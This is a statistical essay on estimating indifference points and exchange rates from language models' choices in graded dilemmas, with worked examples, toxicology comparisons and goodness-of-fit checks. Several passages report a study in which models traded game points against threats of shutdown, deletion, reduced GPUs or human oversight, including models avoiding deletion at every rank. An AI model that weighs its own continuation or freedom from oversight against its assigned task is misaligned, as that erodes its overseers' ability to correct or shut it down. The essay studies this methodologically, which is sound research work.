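The critic also tested a wording in which each option stated who would be saved and who would die. The options in the original prompt gave only the number of people saved and left out what happened to the other group, so a model could interpret the question as a choice between two pieces of good news.

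The new wording changed GPT-4o's exchange rates far more than most choices of link would. In the critic's rerun, one Japanese life was worth 6.2 US lives with the original wording and 1.7 with the new one, and the value of one atheist life fell from 5.9 Christian lives to 1.4. The countries and religions kept the same order, but the exchange rates between them shrank by a factor of about four.

| Change | Factor by which the exchange rate changes |
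|---|---|
| Logistic to probit link, lying example on a log axis | 1.04 |
| Complementary log-log to log-log link, same example | 1.3 |
| One more or one fewer lie in 40 runs at N = 100, same example | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Linear to log axis, same example | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| Linear to log axis, levels of 50 and 200 around the crossing | 1.25 |
| Linear to log axis, levels of 10 and 1,000 around the crossing | 5 |
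| Stating who dies, GPT-4o on countries or religions | about 4 |

The last row comes from a real model and the others from invented data, so the comparison is only approximate. It still suggests that when a study has measurements close to the crossing on both sides, the choice of link function matters little and testing a second wording would be more informative.

Mazeika disputed what the rewording shows, arguing that a prompt that specifies who dies describes a different state of the world, so we should expect different utilities. He also reported that adding that the people "would otherwise die" barely changed the size of the utilities. Letting the model reason before answering, however, brought the exchange rates much closer to 1.

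Under this defence the measurements stand, but they show less. If the rate depends on whether the prompt mentions the people left to die, then the ten-to-one rate describes GPT-4o's answers to one kind of question and does not show what the model would do when its choice decides who lives. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues varied language, punctuation, option labels and the phrasing of the question, and found high correlations between the resulting utilities. These checks do not remove the limit, because they did not change the outcomes themselves, and because the ratio between two outcomes can change a lot even when the correlation across hundreds of them is high.

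Rewording can remove the indifference point from the tested range. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reruns an earlier study of trolley problems, in which a model decides whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The original prompt asked for advice ("Should I pull the lever?"), always listed "Yes" before "No" and named the scenario without describing it. With a prompt reworded to address the advisory framing and possible memorisation, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 99 to 100 percent of the time.

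A shift that large would have a much larger effect than any choice of link or axis. In the lying example, suppose a new wording raised the lying rate at 100 people from 40 to 99 percent. With the original wording, the logistic curve on a logarithmic axis would reach 99 percent only when the lie protected about 12.5 million people.

The context around the question can matter too. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found that the setting in which a model is deployed changes how it ranks countries. A report of an exchange rate therefore needs to include the prompt and deployment context as well as the link function and stakes axis.

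## How far can the curve be trusted beyond the stakes tested?

A fitted curve is usually reliable for only a short distance beyond the highest stakes tested. In the lying example, the eight fitted curves put the indifference point between 133 and 313 people, depending on the link and axis. Their estimates of how many people the lie must protect before the model tells it in 99 percent of runs vary far more, from 339 to 10 billion, which is more than the world's population.

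### From 40 percent to 99 percent

Every curve in this table passes exactly through 20 percent at 10 people and 40 percent at 100.

| Link | People needed for 90%, log axis | People needed for 99%, log axis | People needed for 99%, linear axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 6,600 | 45,000 | 339 |
| Probit | 41,000 | 2.4 million | 495 |
| Logistic | 45,000 | 12.5 million | 559 |
| Log-log | 690,000 | 10 billion | 821 |

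The links differ in how quickly the remaining truthful runs disappear. When t, the straight line a + b × g(N), is large, the share of truthful runs is:

complementary log-log: 1 − p = exp(−e^t)

probit: 1 − p ≈ e^(−t²/2)/(t√(2π))

logistic and log-log: 1 − p ≈ e^(−t)

On a logarithmic axis, t rises by b with each tenfold increase in N. Cutting the truthful share from 1 percent to 0.1 percent takes 3 times as many people with the complementary log-log link, 20 times as many with the probit, 230 times as many with the logistic and 12,000 times as many with the log-log.

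The logistic and log-log curves have the same tail formula but different slopes. The log-log curve climbs quickly through low probabilities, so it needs a slope of only 0.563 to get from 20 to 40 percent, while the logistic curve needs 0.981. Because of its lower slope, the log-log curve approaches 100 percent much more slowly.

How much the stakes must grow for the curve to reach 99 percent depends on whether the stakes axis is linear or logarithmic. To get there from 40 percent, the logistic curve must rise 5.1 times as far in log-odds as it did between the two tested levels. That takes 5.1 more steps of 90 people on a linear axis, but 5.1 more tenfold increases on a logarithmic one.

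Sampling error also grows with distance from the tested stakes. Including the third level (22 lies in 40 runs at 1,000 people) moves the 99 percent point of the logistic fit on a logarithmic axis from 12.5 million people to about 370 million. The 95 percent confidence interval for that point runs from about 1 million to 2 × 10^19 people, while the interval for the indifference point in the same fit runs from 150 to 7,400.

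Predicting the lying rate at given stakes is easier than predicting the stakes for a given rate, because the curves flatten near the top. At 1 million people, the four curves on the logarithmic axis predict lying rates between 91 and almost 100 percent. That range may be precise enough for some purposes, provided the logarithmic axis is right and the model's lying rate doesn't level off below 100 percent.

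Testing higher stakes is often the best solution. At 1,000 people, the curves on the logarithmic axis predict lying rates of 59 to 69 percent, while those on the linear axis predict more than 99 percent, so 40 runs would easily separate the two groups. Checking a 99 percent rate takes more runs but is still practical. If a model lies in all of about 300 independent runs at one stakes level, researchers can be 95 percent confident that its true rate there is at least 99 percent.

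### Switch points outside the scale

Mikaelson and colleagues published many indifference points that lie outside the range they tested. They ran the points game on eight models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. Option 3 earned the most points but brought one of five threats: less GPU power, restricted capabilities, shutdown, human oversight or a chance of deletion. In a sixth version, option 2 earned free time instead. They tested each threat or reward at intensities ranked from 0 to 10, with 50 runs at each rank, or 550 runs for each of the 48 combinations of model and stimulus.

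For each combination, they fitted a logistic curve on a linear axis and calculated the switch point as minus the intercept divided by the slope. They report switch points for 31 combinations, ranging from −51 to 69, with only 16 between 0 and 10. The other 17 combinations have no fitted switch point, in most cases because the model's choices never varied.

Values outside the scale have no clear meaning in this game. The prompts define rank 0 as no reduction in GPU power and rank 10 as the worst reduction imaginable, so a switch at 16 would require a reduction worse than the worst imaginable, and a switch at −5 would require less than no reduction.

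GPT-5's fitted switch point for GPU reduction lies beyond the ranks tested. Its choice probability varied by only 6 percentage points across the 11 ranks, or 3 runs in 50. The published coefficients imply that the probability of taking the most points falls from 99.9 percent at rank 0 to 93 percent at rank 10, with GPT-5 choosing otherwise in about 11 of the 550 runs. Extrapolating from that small decline puts the switch, where the probability reaches 50 percent, at rank 16.4. Other links that match the fitted probabilities at ranks 5 and 10 would put it at about 16 (log-log), 19 (probit) or 22 (complementary log-log).

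A significance test does not prevent this problem. The slope for GPT-5 and GPU reduction has a p-value of 0.004, which is good evidence that its choices changed with rank but does not show where they would reach 50 percent. Of the 23 combinations with significant slopes, the study's text counts 15 with switch points inside the scale, but its table contains 16: five each for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, four for GPT-4o, and one each for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

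The switch point is calculated by dividing by the slope, so when the slope is close to zero, a small change in it can move the switch point from one end of the scale to the other. GPT-3.5 Turbo had no significant slopes, and its switch points ranged from −51 for free time to 69 for oversight.

Switch points estimated beyond the tested scale were unstable in a follow-up experiment, in which Mikaelson and colleagues added a sentence stating that this was the final round of the game and ran each rank ten times. GPT-5's switch point for GPU reduction went from 16.4 to −27.9, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's switch point for deletion went from 65 to −14. GPT-4o's switch point for GPU reduction, which was inside the scale, barely changed, from 2.27 to 2.26.

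Some estimates inside the scale also moved, such as GPT-4o's switch point for oversight, which fell from 7.3 to 3.8. Some just outside it were fairly stable, such as GPT-5's switch point for shutdown, which changed only from 12.3 to 13.8. The original fitted curve for shutdown had fallen to about 66 percent at rank 10, so reaching the switch point required a much shorter extrapolation than it did for GPU reduction.

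The same problem occurs at the low end of the scale. In the pain version of the game, one of the models Keeling and colleagues tested chose the option with the most points in 14 of 50 runs at a pain rating of 1, 15 at a rating of 2, 1 at a rating of 3 and none above that. A logistic curve fitted to these counts on a linear axis crosses 50 percent at a rating of about 0.55 and predicts that the model would choose that option in about 66 percent of runs at zero pain. In the control that did not mention pain, the model chose it in 100 percent of runs, although the control used a different prompt and is therefore an inexact test of the curve.

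### Prices beyond €1,000

Reporting a bound is a safer way to handle a missing crossing, and Cedro and colleagues did this for individual prices. Mixtral 8x22B accepted even the smallest rewards for waiting an extra hour for food, so they recorded its price as below €0.10. It always refused a shock at half the user's pain tolerance, so they recorded its price for that as above €1,000.

Their averages, however, appear to include these bounds as exact prices. Mixtral's average across the four scenarios is €252.72, which equals (7.95 + 2.84 + 0.10 + 1,000)/4. The published averages for the hunger and pain scenarios, and for the Dutch and Chinese versions of the waiting scenario, follow the same pattern.

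An average calculated this way depends mostly on the highest amount the researchers tested. If they had tested amounts up to €10,000 and Mixtral had still refused the shock, its average would have been about €2,503, even though the model was the same.

The bound also affects how Mixtral's average price compares with those of other models. That average is the highest of the six, about five times GPT-4o's. Cedro and colleagues also averaged each model's rank across the scenarios, and by that measure Mixtral is the fourth cheapest. The bound doesn't affect the ranks here because any price above €1,000 is the highest in the pain scenario. It doesn't affect Mixtral's median price either, which is about €5.40 whether its price for the shock is €1,001 or €1 million.

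Prices can also leave the tested range when only the wording changes. Llama 3.3 70B's price for waiting an hour was €0.96 in English but above €1,000 in Chinese. This shift could not be predicted from a curve fitted to the English answers, because it is unrelated to the stakes axis.

### Sixty years of low-dose extrapolation

Toxicologists face the same difficulty at the low end of the curve. They can give animals high doses and count tumours, but regulators want to know the "virtually safe dose", which causes perhaps one extra cancer per million people. An experiment large enough to observe such a rare effect is impractical, so toxicologists have to extrapolate from the high doses.

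The National Academies' *Problems of Risk Estimation*, a report chapter on contaminants in US drinking water, compares two curves' predictions of how much a very low daily exposure to the toxic chemical TCDD would shrink an animal's thymus, an organ of the immune system. One is a probit curve and the other a logistic curve, both on a logarithmic dose axis (log-normal and log-logistic). The log-logistic curve has a heavier tail and, as expected, predicted a larger effect in every group, by a factor of about 5 for female rats, 50 for male rats and 500 for male mice.

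The chapter also shows that a single curve can reveal little when the data are sparse. In a study of the disinfectant hexachlorophene, brain lesions appeared in 10 of 20 rats in one high-dose group, in 3 of 20 in another, and in none of the low-dose rats. A log-logistic curve gave a lifetime risk of about 3 in 100,000 at a supposedly acceptable human dose, with a 95 percent interval from 3 in 100 million to almost 1 in 10.

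Larger experiments narrow the gap but do not close it. In one of the largest, George Bailey and colleagues exposed rainbow trout to a carcinogen. They used more than 40,000 fish and measured effects down to one cancer in 5,000 animals, according to *Indoles Derived From Glucobrassicin*, a review of cancer prevention research. They then extrapolated to one cancer in a million. Idahosa-Taylor (2012), in *Critical Evaluation of Evidence Concerning the Empirical Form of Dose-Response Relationships*, gives the resulting doses in parts per billion:

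| Method | Virtually safe dose, liver cancer | Virtually safe dose, stomach cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line down from high-dose data | 0.126 | 0.326 |
| Ryzin-Rai model | 66 | 460 |
| Logit-type model | 158 | 120 |
| Probit model on log dose | 186 | 1,813 |

The last three methods fit best of the curves tried. They agree within a factor of 3 for liver cancer but differ by a factor of 15 for stomach cancer, where the low-dose data were noisier. The straight line, a cautious regulatory default, gives doses hundreds to thousands of times lower.

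The choice of axis has caused disputes in toxicology as well. In the 1970s, a US government centre gave a carcinogen to 24,192 mice, and its researchers concluded that there was no safe threshold. Critics reanalysed the data and disagreed. According to Idahosa-Taylor, two other scientists, Purchase and Auton, plotted the same tumour rates in two ways. The data seemed to show a threshold when dose was on a logarithmic axis and tumour rate on a linear one, but the threshold was much less apparent when both axes were logarithmic. They calculated that detecting the observed change in bladder cancer at the lowest dose would have taken 27,000 mice in that group alone.

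### How regulators limit extrapolation

Regulators responded partly by relying less on the curve. Crump (1984) proposed a benchmark dose, a lower confidence limit on the dose that produces a small increase in the effect. The increase should be large enough that the result does not depend critically on the choice of model.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applies a similar idea in its cancer guidelines. Toxicologists use a fitted curve to find a "point of departure", which should be near the lower end of the tested doses. In that range, according to a National Academies report on the method, logit and probit models should give similar doses for a given response, although their lower confidence limits may differ more. Below the point of departure, the default is to draw a straight line down to zero instead of following the fitted curve.

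British agencies have preferred to keep exposure to such carcinogens as low as reasonably achievable, according to Idahosa-Taylor. To set priorities, toxicologists can also calculate a margin of exposure, which divides a dose from the animal data by the dose people receive. They generally treat a margin above 10,000 as of low concern. This method avoids estimating a tiny risk from the curve, but interpreting the margin still involves assumptions about the curve's shape.

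The equivalent for a graded dilemma is to report the stakes at a choice probability that the data cover. In the lying example, the estimated stakes at which the model lies in 30 percent of runs range from 33 to 37 people across the four links on a logarithmic axis, and from 56 to 61 on a linear axis. The largest of these estimates is less than twice the smallest, whereas at 99 percent the largest is about 30 million times the smallest.

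The straight-line default is harder to apply here because it overestimates risk only if the true curve bends upward at low doses. In the lying example, a straight line from 20 percent at 10 people to zero at zero people predicts that the model would lie in 2 percent of runs to protect one person. All four curves on the logarithmic axis predict 6 to 9 percent, so the line would not be a cautious estimate for someone worried about lies at low stakes.

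Unlike toxicologists, researchers testing language models can often test the stakes they care about, simply by changing "100 people" to "1 million people" in a prompt. They still have to extrapolate when the scale has a natural end, as in the points game, or when the stakes become so large that the model may no longer respond as if the scenario were real.

### When there is no indifference point

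A language model may refuse to trade away a value whatever the stakes. Its true curve may then level off below 50 percent and have no indifference point. Standard toxicology models rule this out by assuming that everyone responds to a large enough dose. A trade-off curve with a ceiling of 1 likewise assumes that the language model will trade the value away if the stakes are high enough.

The two-point data cannot rule out a limit. This logistic curve has a ceiling of 45 percent and passes exactly through both points:

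p = 0.45 × N/(N + 12.5)

A curve can give 20 percent at 10 people and 40 percent at 100 without ever reaching 50 percent. A researcher who assumed a ceiling of 100 percent would then report an indifference point of 259 people, even though the model has no indifference point.

Higher stakes separate the two possibilities (all the curves below use a logarithmic axis):

| People protected | Complementary log-log | Logistic | Probit | Log-log | Logistic with 45% ceiling |
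|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69% | 64% | 63% | 59% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 83% | 82% | 74% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 97% | 98% | 91% | 45% |

Testing one more level of stakes may not be enough. The invented result of 22 lies in 40 runs at 1,000 people looks like the curve has crossed 50 percent, but a model with a true rate of 44 percent would produce at least 22 lies about one time in eight. At 10,000 people, 40 runs would usually distinguish a plateau at 45 percent from a rise to 83 percent. Showing that the plateau is below 50 percent would take more runs. If the model lied in 45 percent of them, the 95 percent interval would exclude 50 percent after about 400 runs.

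A very slow rise can look like a plateau, so researchers need to test several stakes levels well above the point where the curve seems to flatten, with enough runs at each to detect a further rise. Even then, they can show only that the model does not cross 50 percent within the tested range. It might still do so at higher stakes.

A flat curve can also mean that the model is ignoring the stakes. In 14 of the 48 combinations that Mikaelson and colleagues tested, the model's choices did not vary at all. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, took the most points at every rank of shutdown, up to the longest imaginable. It avoided deletion at every rank above zero, so it was not ignoring threats in general. But this does not show whether it considered the length of the shutdown and dismissed it, or paid no attention to the rank.

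A control dilemma could help show whether a flat curve reflects how the model treats honesty or a failure to process the numbers. Researchers could give the model the same numbers in a choice that involves no lie, such as rescuing either N people or a fixed group of 50. If the model switches as N rises in that choice, but its curve stays flat when it has to lie, it is probably processing the numbers correctly and treating honesty differently.

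Another test is to make the violation smaller. If a model refuses to tell a serious lie at any stakes but tells a trivial one to protect ten people, its limit depends on how serious the lie is. If it refuses both at any stakes, it may be following a rule against lying. Mixtral's refusals of pain look more like rule-following, because it turned down €1,000 even when the shock was at 10 percent of the user's tolerance. But some models in the same study rejected exactly €1,000 while accepting nearby amounts, so this evidence is weaker than it seems.

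Researchers should also check each wording separately, because a pooled plateau at 45 percent could come from a model that lies in 45 percent of runs with every wording, or from one that always lies with 45 percent of the wordings and never with the rest. In the second case, some wordings have an indifference point and others do not, and the pooled curve describes neither group.

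## How can one tell whether a curve fits?

Researchers test whether a trade-off curve fits by comparing it with the data at each level of stakes and checking whether the gaps are larger than chance would produce. They then use the curve to predict choices at a level they left out of the fit. These checks detect a wrong stakes axis much more easily than a wrong link. Several popular measures, including a significant slope and high classification accuracy, may detect neither.

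Most of the examples below use the three-level version of the lying data, in which the model lies in 8 of 40 runs at 10 people, 16 at 100 and 22 at 1,000.

### Plots and residuals

The simplest check is to plot the probabilities, transformed by the link function, against each stakes axis and look for a straight line. The observed log-odds of lying are −1.39, −0.41 and 0.20. On a logarithmic axis, the levels are equally spaced and the log-odds rise by 0.98 and then 0.61, so the line bends slightly. On a linear axis, the first rise spans 90 people and the second spans 900, so the line becomes 16 times flatter after the second level.

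A plot also makes plateaus and reversals easy to see. It needs error bars, because each of these log-odds has a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4. Levels at which the model always or never lies have infinite log-odds, so they can't be plotted directly. A common fix is to add half a run to each count, which puts 0 lies in 40 runs at −4.4 and 0 lies in 400 runs at −6.7. The height of such a point depends mostly on the number of runs, so it is weak evidence about whether the line is straight.

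Residuals put numbers on the misses. A Pearson residual is the observed number of lies minus the number the curve predicts, divided by the binomial standard deviation. These are the residuals for logistic fits on the two axes:

| People protected | Lies | Predicted, log axis | Residual | Predicted, linear axis | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 8.6 | −0.2 | 11.4 | −1.2 |
| 100 | 16 | 14.9 | 0.4 | 12.3 | 1.3 |
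| 1,000 | 22 | 22.6 | −0.2 | 22.3 | −0.1 |

Residuals above 2 or below -2 usually deserve attention, and none of these is that large. The linear fit is worse, but its residual at 1,000 people is tiny. On a linear axis, that level is so far from the other two that it determines the slope almost alone, so the curve passes close to the observed value there, whatever that value is.

To find levels with this much influence, Wichmann and Hill suggest a jackknife, which refits the curve leaving out one level at a time. On the logarithmic axis, the indifference point is 468 people with all three levels. It is 467 without the lowest level, 559 without the middle one and 259 without the highest, so the exchange rate depends mostly on the results at 1,000 people.

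Residuals can show where the fit is poor on both axes. For GPT-4o in the pain game, both logistic fits predict too many avoidances at a rating of 2, with residuals of −2.9 on the linear axis and −2.5 on the logarithmic one.

### Deviance and simulated p-values

Deviance combines the misses at all levels into one number:

D = 2 × Σ [y ln(y/(np)) + (n − y) ln((n − y)/(n(1 − p)))]

Here y is the number of lies in n runs and p is the fitted probability. D is zero when the curve passes through every point. You can't test a curve with two free parameters on only two levels, because it always passes through both points.

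| Curve fitted to all three levels | Deviance | p-value | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-log, log axis | 0.07 | 0.79 | 443 |
| Probit, log axis | 0.17 | 0.68 | 467 |
| Logistic, log axis | 0.21 | 0.65 | 468 |
| Complementary log-log, log axis | 0.34 | 0.56 | 500 |
| Logistic, linear axis | 3.09 | 0.08 | about 800 |

The p-value is the chance of a deviance at least this large if the curve is right. These values come from a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom (three levels minus two fitted numbers). At the usual 5 percent threshold, the test rejects none of the five curves, even though their indifference points range from 443 to 800 people.

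The chi-square distribution only approximates the distribution of the deviance, and Wichmann and Hill found no simple rule for when the approximation is good enough in small experiments. They recommend simulation instead. Researchers generate 10,000 datasets from the fitted curve, calculate the deviance of each, and count how many of these deviances exceed the observed one.

With few levels, it matters whether one refits the curve to each simulated dataset. Wichmann and Hill did not, so their comparison distribution has as many degrees of freedom as there are levels. For the linear fit above, skipping the refit would raise the p-value from 0.08 to about 0.38. Refitting is better for a graded dilemma with three or four levels, because the observed deviance also comes from a curve fitted to its own data.

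The deviance can test fit only if the counts stay grouped by level. Mikaelson and colleagues expanded theirs into single yes-or-no outcomes, which leaves the fitted curve unchanged but would invalidate this test. For the logistic fit on the logarithmic axis, the expanded data have a deviance of 149 on 118 degrees of freedom. A chi-square table gives a p-value of about 0.03, which would wrongly suggest that an excellent fit is poor.

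A large deviance can have several causes. The curve may have the wrong shape, runs may depend on one another, or behaviour may change during the experiment, for example because a provider changes a hosted model partway through. When Huang sent identical prompts to three models again, days to weeks later, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8 percent and GPT-5.6 Luna 85.6 percent. Random sampling could explain many of Luna's changes. Running the stakes levels in random order keeps any real drift from looking like an effect of the stakes.

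### The link test, AIC and BIC

Pregibon's link test checks for a bend in the data that the curve does not capture. Researchers refit the data with one extra term, the square of the fitted line t, whose coefficient should be near zero if the link and axis are right. The test adds information only with four or more levels, because with three the extra term makes the fit exact and the test repeats the deviance test.

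A significant squared term could mean a wrong axis, a skewed link or a ceiling below 1, since all three bend the line. The test also can barely distinguish logistic from probit curves when the levels are centred on the indifference point. The differences between those curves are equal and opposite on the two sides of 50 percent, so a squared term, which has the same sign on both sides, captures almost none of them.

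The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) rank curves by fit, with a penalty for each estimated parameter. The penalty is 2 for AIC and ln(n) for BIC, where n is the number of observations. All five curves in the table have two estimated parameters, so both criteria rank them by deviance alone. The curve on the linear axis scores about 3 points worse than the four on the logarithmic axis, which is mild evidence against the linear axis. Those four are within 0.3 points of each other, too close to favor any of their links.

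BIC's penalty for an extra shape parameter depends on what counts as an observation. The penalty is 4.8 if the 120 runs are the observations, but only 1.1 if the three levels are. When runs of the same wording give similar answers, the appropriate number of observations is somewhere between 3 and 120.

Neither criterion shows that the better-scoring curve fits well. In the GPT-4o pain data, the logarithmic axis gives an AIC about 2.4 points lower than the linear axis, but both curves are far from the data at a rating of 2.

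Strasburger found that goodness of fit could not distinguish a Weibull from a logistic curve in data from human observers, although the two gave different thresholds. In the lying data, the logistic and the complementary log-log curve (a Weibull curve in plain N) also fit almost equally well, but the complementary log-log curve puts the indifference point 32 people higher.

### Predicting the highest stakes

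A harder test is to leave out the result at the highest level and predict it from the others. Suppose researchers fit each curve only to the results at 10 and 100 people. The four curves on the logarithmic axis predict lying rates of 59 to 69 percent at 1,000 people, while the logistic curve on the linear axis predicts nearly 100 percent.

The model then lies in 22 of 40 runs, or 55 percent, which rules out that particular linear curve. The result hardly distinguishes between the link functions. If the log-log curve were exactly right, the model would lie in 22 or fewer runs about 35 percent of the time, compared with about 15 percent for the logistic curve and about 5 percent for the complementary log-log.

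Rejecting one curve on the linear axis is not enough to reject the axis itself. The rates at 10 and 100 people have sampling error, which the linear axis magnifies at 1,000 because the distance from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the distance from 10 to 100. With 40 runs at each lower level, the 95 percent interval for the predicted rate at 1,000 extends from about 27 percent to almost 100 percent, so a much shallower curve on the linear axis remains possible. This is why the deviance test on all three levels gave a p-value of 0.08 rather than a much smaller one.

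More data would settle whether the linear axis fits. With 100 runs per level and the same lying rates, its p-value would fall to about 0.005. Adding one higher level would take fewer runs. If the model also lied in 28 of 40 runs at 10,000 people, the deviance on two degrees of freedom would be 9.1 for the linear axis (a p-value of about 0.01) and 0.3 for the logarithmic axis.

Telling the links apart requires even higher stakes. At 100,000 people, the predictions on the logarithmic axis are 84 percent for the log-log curve, 93 percent for the logistic and probit, and 99.8 percent for the complementary log-log. If the model lied in all 40 runs at that level, that would be strong evidence against the log-log curve, under which such a result would occur about once in 900 attempts, compared with about once in 20 under the logistic. No realistic number of runs would separate the logistic from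 the probit, because their predictions differ by less than one point.

These comparisons ignore the uncertainty in the predictions. With 40 runs at each lower level, the logistic prediction at 100,000 people has a 95 percent interval from 29 to 99.7 percent, far wider than the differences between the links' predictions. About 1,000 runs at each lower level would narrow the interval to 86 to 96 percent. A few truthful answers at very high stakes would count against the complementary log-log curve, but they could equally come from a small, constant rate of refusals that puts a ceiling on the curve.

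Huang tested a logistic fit of how question format shifts Claude Haiku 4.5's answers by using it to predict the shifts for ten new dilemmas. The test held out dilemmas rather than stakes. Huang recorded the predictions before decoding the new answers. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average pull of the answer word was predicted to be −0.44 and observed to be −0.49. The average pull of the option's position was predicted to be −0.37 and observed to be −0.32.

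The predictions were less accurate for individual dilemmas than for the averages. Predicted and observed shifts correlated at only 0.20 for the answer word and 0.39 for position, so errors on different dilemmas partly cancelled in the averages. For position, reusing the average from the old dilemmas would have been more accurate than the fit.

A hold-out test should therefore report each level separately and compare the curve with a simple baseline. In the lying example, the obvious baseline predicts that the rate stays at 40 percent, which misses the observed 55 percent by 15 points. The logistic curve on the logarithmic axis does only a little better, missing by 9 points.

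### Perfect separation

When a model switches all at once, the slope has no finite estimate. Mikaelson and colleagues found such a switch in Claude Opus 4.1, which took the most points in every run when the chance of deletion was ranked 0 and in no run at ranks 1 to 10. They report a switch point of 0.50 and a slope of −4.61.

A logistic curve with those values predicts that the model would give up the points in about 9 percent of runs at rank 0, or four or five runs in 50. The model never did, so making the curve steeper always improves the fit. The data don't determine the switch point either, because a steep enough curve fits equally well wherever that point falls between ranks 0 and 1, and 0.50 is only the midpoint.

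The published slope seems to come from a penalty on steep curves. It matches a fit that subtracts half the squared slope from the log-likelihood, which some software does by default, although the paper describes ordinary maximum likelihood. The same penalty explains why the slope was only −2.54 in the follow-up experiment, where Claude Opus 4.1 switched just as abruptly. That experiment had fewer runs, ten per rank, so the penalty affected the fit more.

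P-values also become unreliable under perfect separation. The usual Wald test divides the slope by its standard error, and under perfect separation the standard error grows faster than the slope. The p-value can then be large even though the effect is as strong as possible. Mikaelson and colleagues handled this by recording a p-value of zero whenever the software raised an error, but the software did not always raise one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched abruptly between ranks 4 and 5 in the main experiment and between ranks 3 and 4 in the follow-up. The p-value is effectively zero for the first switch and 0.998 for the second.

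A permutation test avoids both extremes. In the follow-up, Sonnet took the most points in 40 of 110 runs, all 40 at the four lowest ranks. If rank made no difference, the chance of that arrangement would be about 1 in 10^30.

The best remedy is to test levels inside the gap. For deletion this is easy, because rank 10 means certain deletion and rank 1 presumably means a chance of about 10 percent. Researchers could test stated chances of 5, 1 and 0.1 percent. If the model still gave up the points every time, it would probably be reacting to any mention of possible deletion instead of weighing the odds. For the number of people protected, researchers could repeatedly test the geometric mean of the gap's two ends. Five such tests would narrow a gap between 10 and 1,000 people to levels about 15 percent apart.

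Penalised likelihood gives a finite slope, but its size can depend on how much data the researchers collected. Firth's method, a common choice, amounts to adding half a run to each count when there are only two levels. If a model never lies at 10 people and always lies at 100, the method gives a slope of 8.8 per tenfold increase with 40 runs per level and 13.4 with 400, even though the model's behaviour is the same.

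If finer levels can't be tested, it is more honest to report the gap itself, such as "between 10 and 100 people", with the number of runs at each end. A milder version of the problem occurs when one level has mixed answers and every other level has unanimous ones. The fitted slope is still infinite, because a vertical curve can pass through the single mixed level at any height.

### Pooled wordings

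Pooling several wordings can make the data more variable than the binomial formula predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion. Suppose the 40 runs at 100 people are split evenly among four wordings, and the model lies 0, 2, 5 and 9 times out of ten. The total is still 16 lies, and the binomial standard error is 7.7 percentage points. But the lying rate clearly differs between wordings. An estimate of the average over similar wordings has a standard error of about 20 points, because it rests on four wordings rather than 40 independent runs.

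To detect this, researchers can calculate the Pearson statistic, the sum of squared residuals, treating each wording at each level as a separate count. Dividing it by its degrees of freedom gives the dispersion, which should be near 1. In this example it is 6.4, so standard errors should be about 2.5 times as large (the square root of 6.4). If the same wordings appear at every level, giving each wording its own indifference point in the fit, or resampling whole wordings in a bootstrap, is better than scaling the standard errors.

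The deviance of the pooled counts can fail to reveal the problem at all. If every level uses the same four wordings ten times each, and some wordings almost always produce the same answer, the total would vary less between repeats of the experiment than the binomial formula predicts. The pooled curve may then seem to fit suspiciously well. Wichmann and Hill note a similar effect in people who switch between cues in a non-random way, although they consider it rare. They suspect that informal removal of outliers causes more of the published fits that are too good to be true.

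Option order is the clearest example of how a smooth curve can fit badly. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no strong preference, it often chose A whichever outcome A stood for, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and averaging the two orders improved their utility model's predictions. In a graded dilemma, however, the same habit could create a flat stretch in the curve. If a model switches to lying at 50 people when the lie is listed first and at 200 when it is listed last, then pooling the two orders equally gives a lying rate of exactly half at every level in between. A smooth curve fitted to the pooled data would give a single indifference point, although the data support a range. Plotting the two orders separately reveals the problem.

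Repeating the same wording helps little. When Huang separated the sources of variation in the models' ratings of the same dilemma, the form of the question accounted for about 90 percent of the variance in the median configuration and repeat sampling for 10 percent. The share due to repeats ranged from 0.7 to 27.9 percent. Forced choices may differ from ratings, but these results suggest that a study with a fixed budget should usually use more wordings rather than more repeats.

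### Curves that change direction

All the curves considered so far either rise or fall throughout. If the true choice probability rises and then falls, as Command R+'s did at the top of the verbal pain scale, none of these curves can fit it, and a fitted exchange rate does not show the reversal.

Small reversals, however, often occur by chance. Mikaelson and colleagues counted a pattern as monotonic only if the observed proportions never changed direction across the 11 ranks, and they classed 22 of 48 combinations as unstable. This rule can class a gradual trade-off as unstable because of sampling noise alone. Suppose a model's true choice probability falls steadily from 100 percent at rank 0 to 0 at rank 10. With 50 runs per rank, the observed proportions would include at least one reversal more than half the time. An abrupt switch from 100 to 0 percent would pass, because there is no sampling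 noise when the true probability is 0 or 100 percent.

A fairer test compares the data with the best-fitting pattern that never changes direction. For example, a model that is expected to lie more often as stakes rise might lie 30 times in 50 at low stakes and 24 times in 50 at higher stakes. The best monotonic pattern gives 27 at both levels. The deviance is about 1.5, so the drop could easily be chance. Command R+'s reversal would fail this test by a very wide margin.

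*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* checked whether fitted utility rises with the number saved. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.9998 across seven models and three kinds of group, and the lowest average for any model and kind of group was 0.9979. These results make it unlikely that the models ignored the numbers or that the fit scrambled their order.

The check does not test the shape of the curve. In the same study, Qwen3.6 Plus has fitted utilities of −2.49 for saving one cockroach, −2.13 for two and −1.94 for 60. The order is right, but a logarithmic curve through the first two values would put 60 cockroaches at about −0.4. Unless those estimates are very noisy, a logarithmic axis exaggerates how much the larger number raises this model's fitted utility.

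### Measures that can mislead

Even a badly chosen curve can have a significant slope, because a significant slope shows only that choices change with the stakes. In the lying data, the slope is significant on both the logarithmic axis (p of about 0.002) and the linear one (p of about 0.006), although the linear curve predicts almost the same lying rate at 10 and 100 people.

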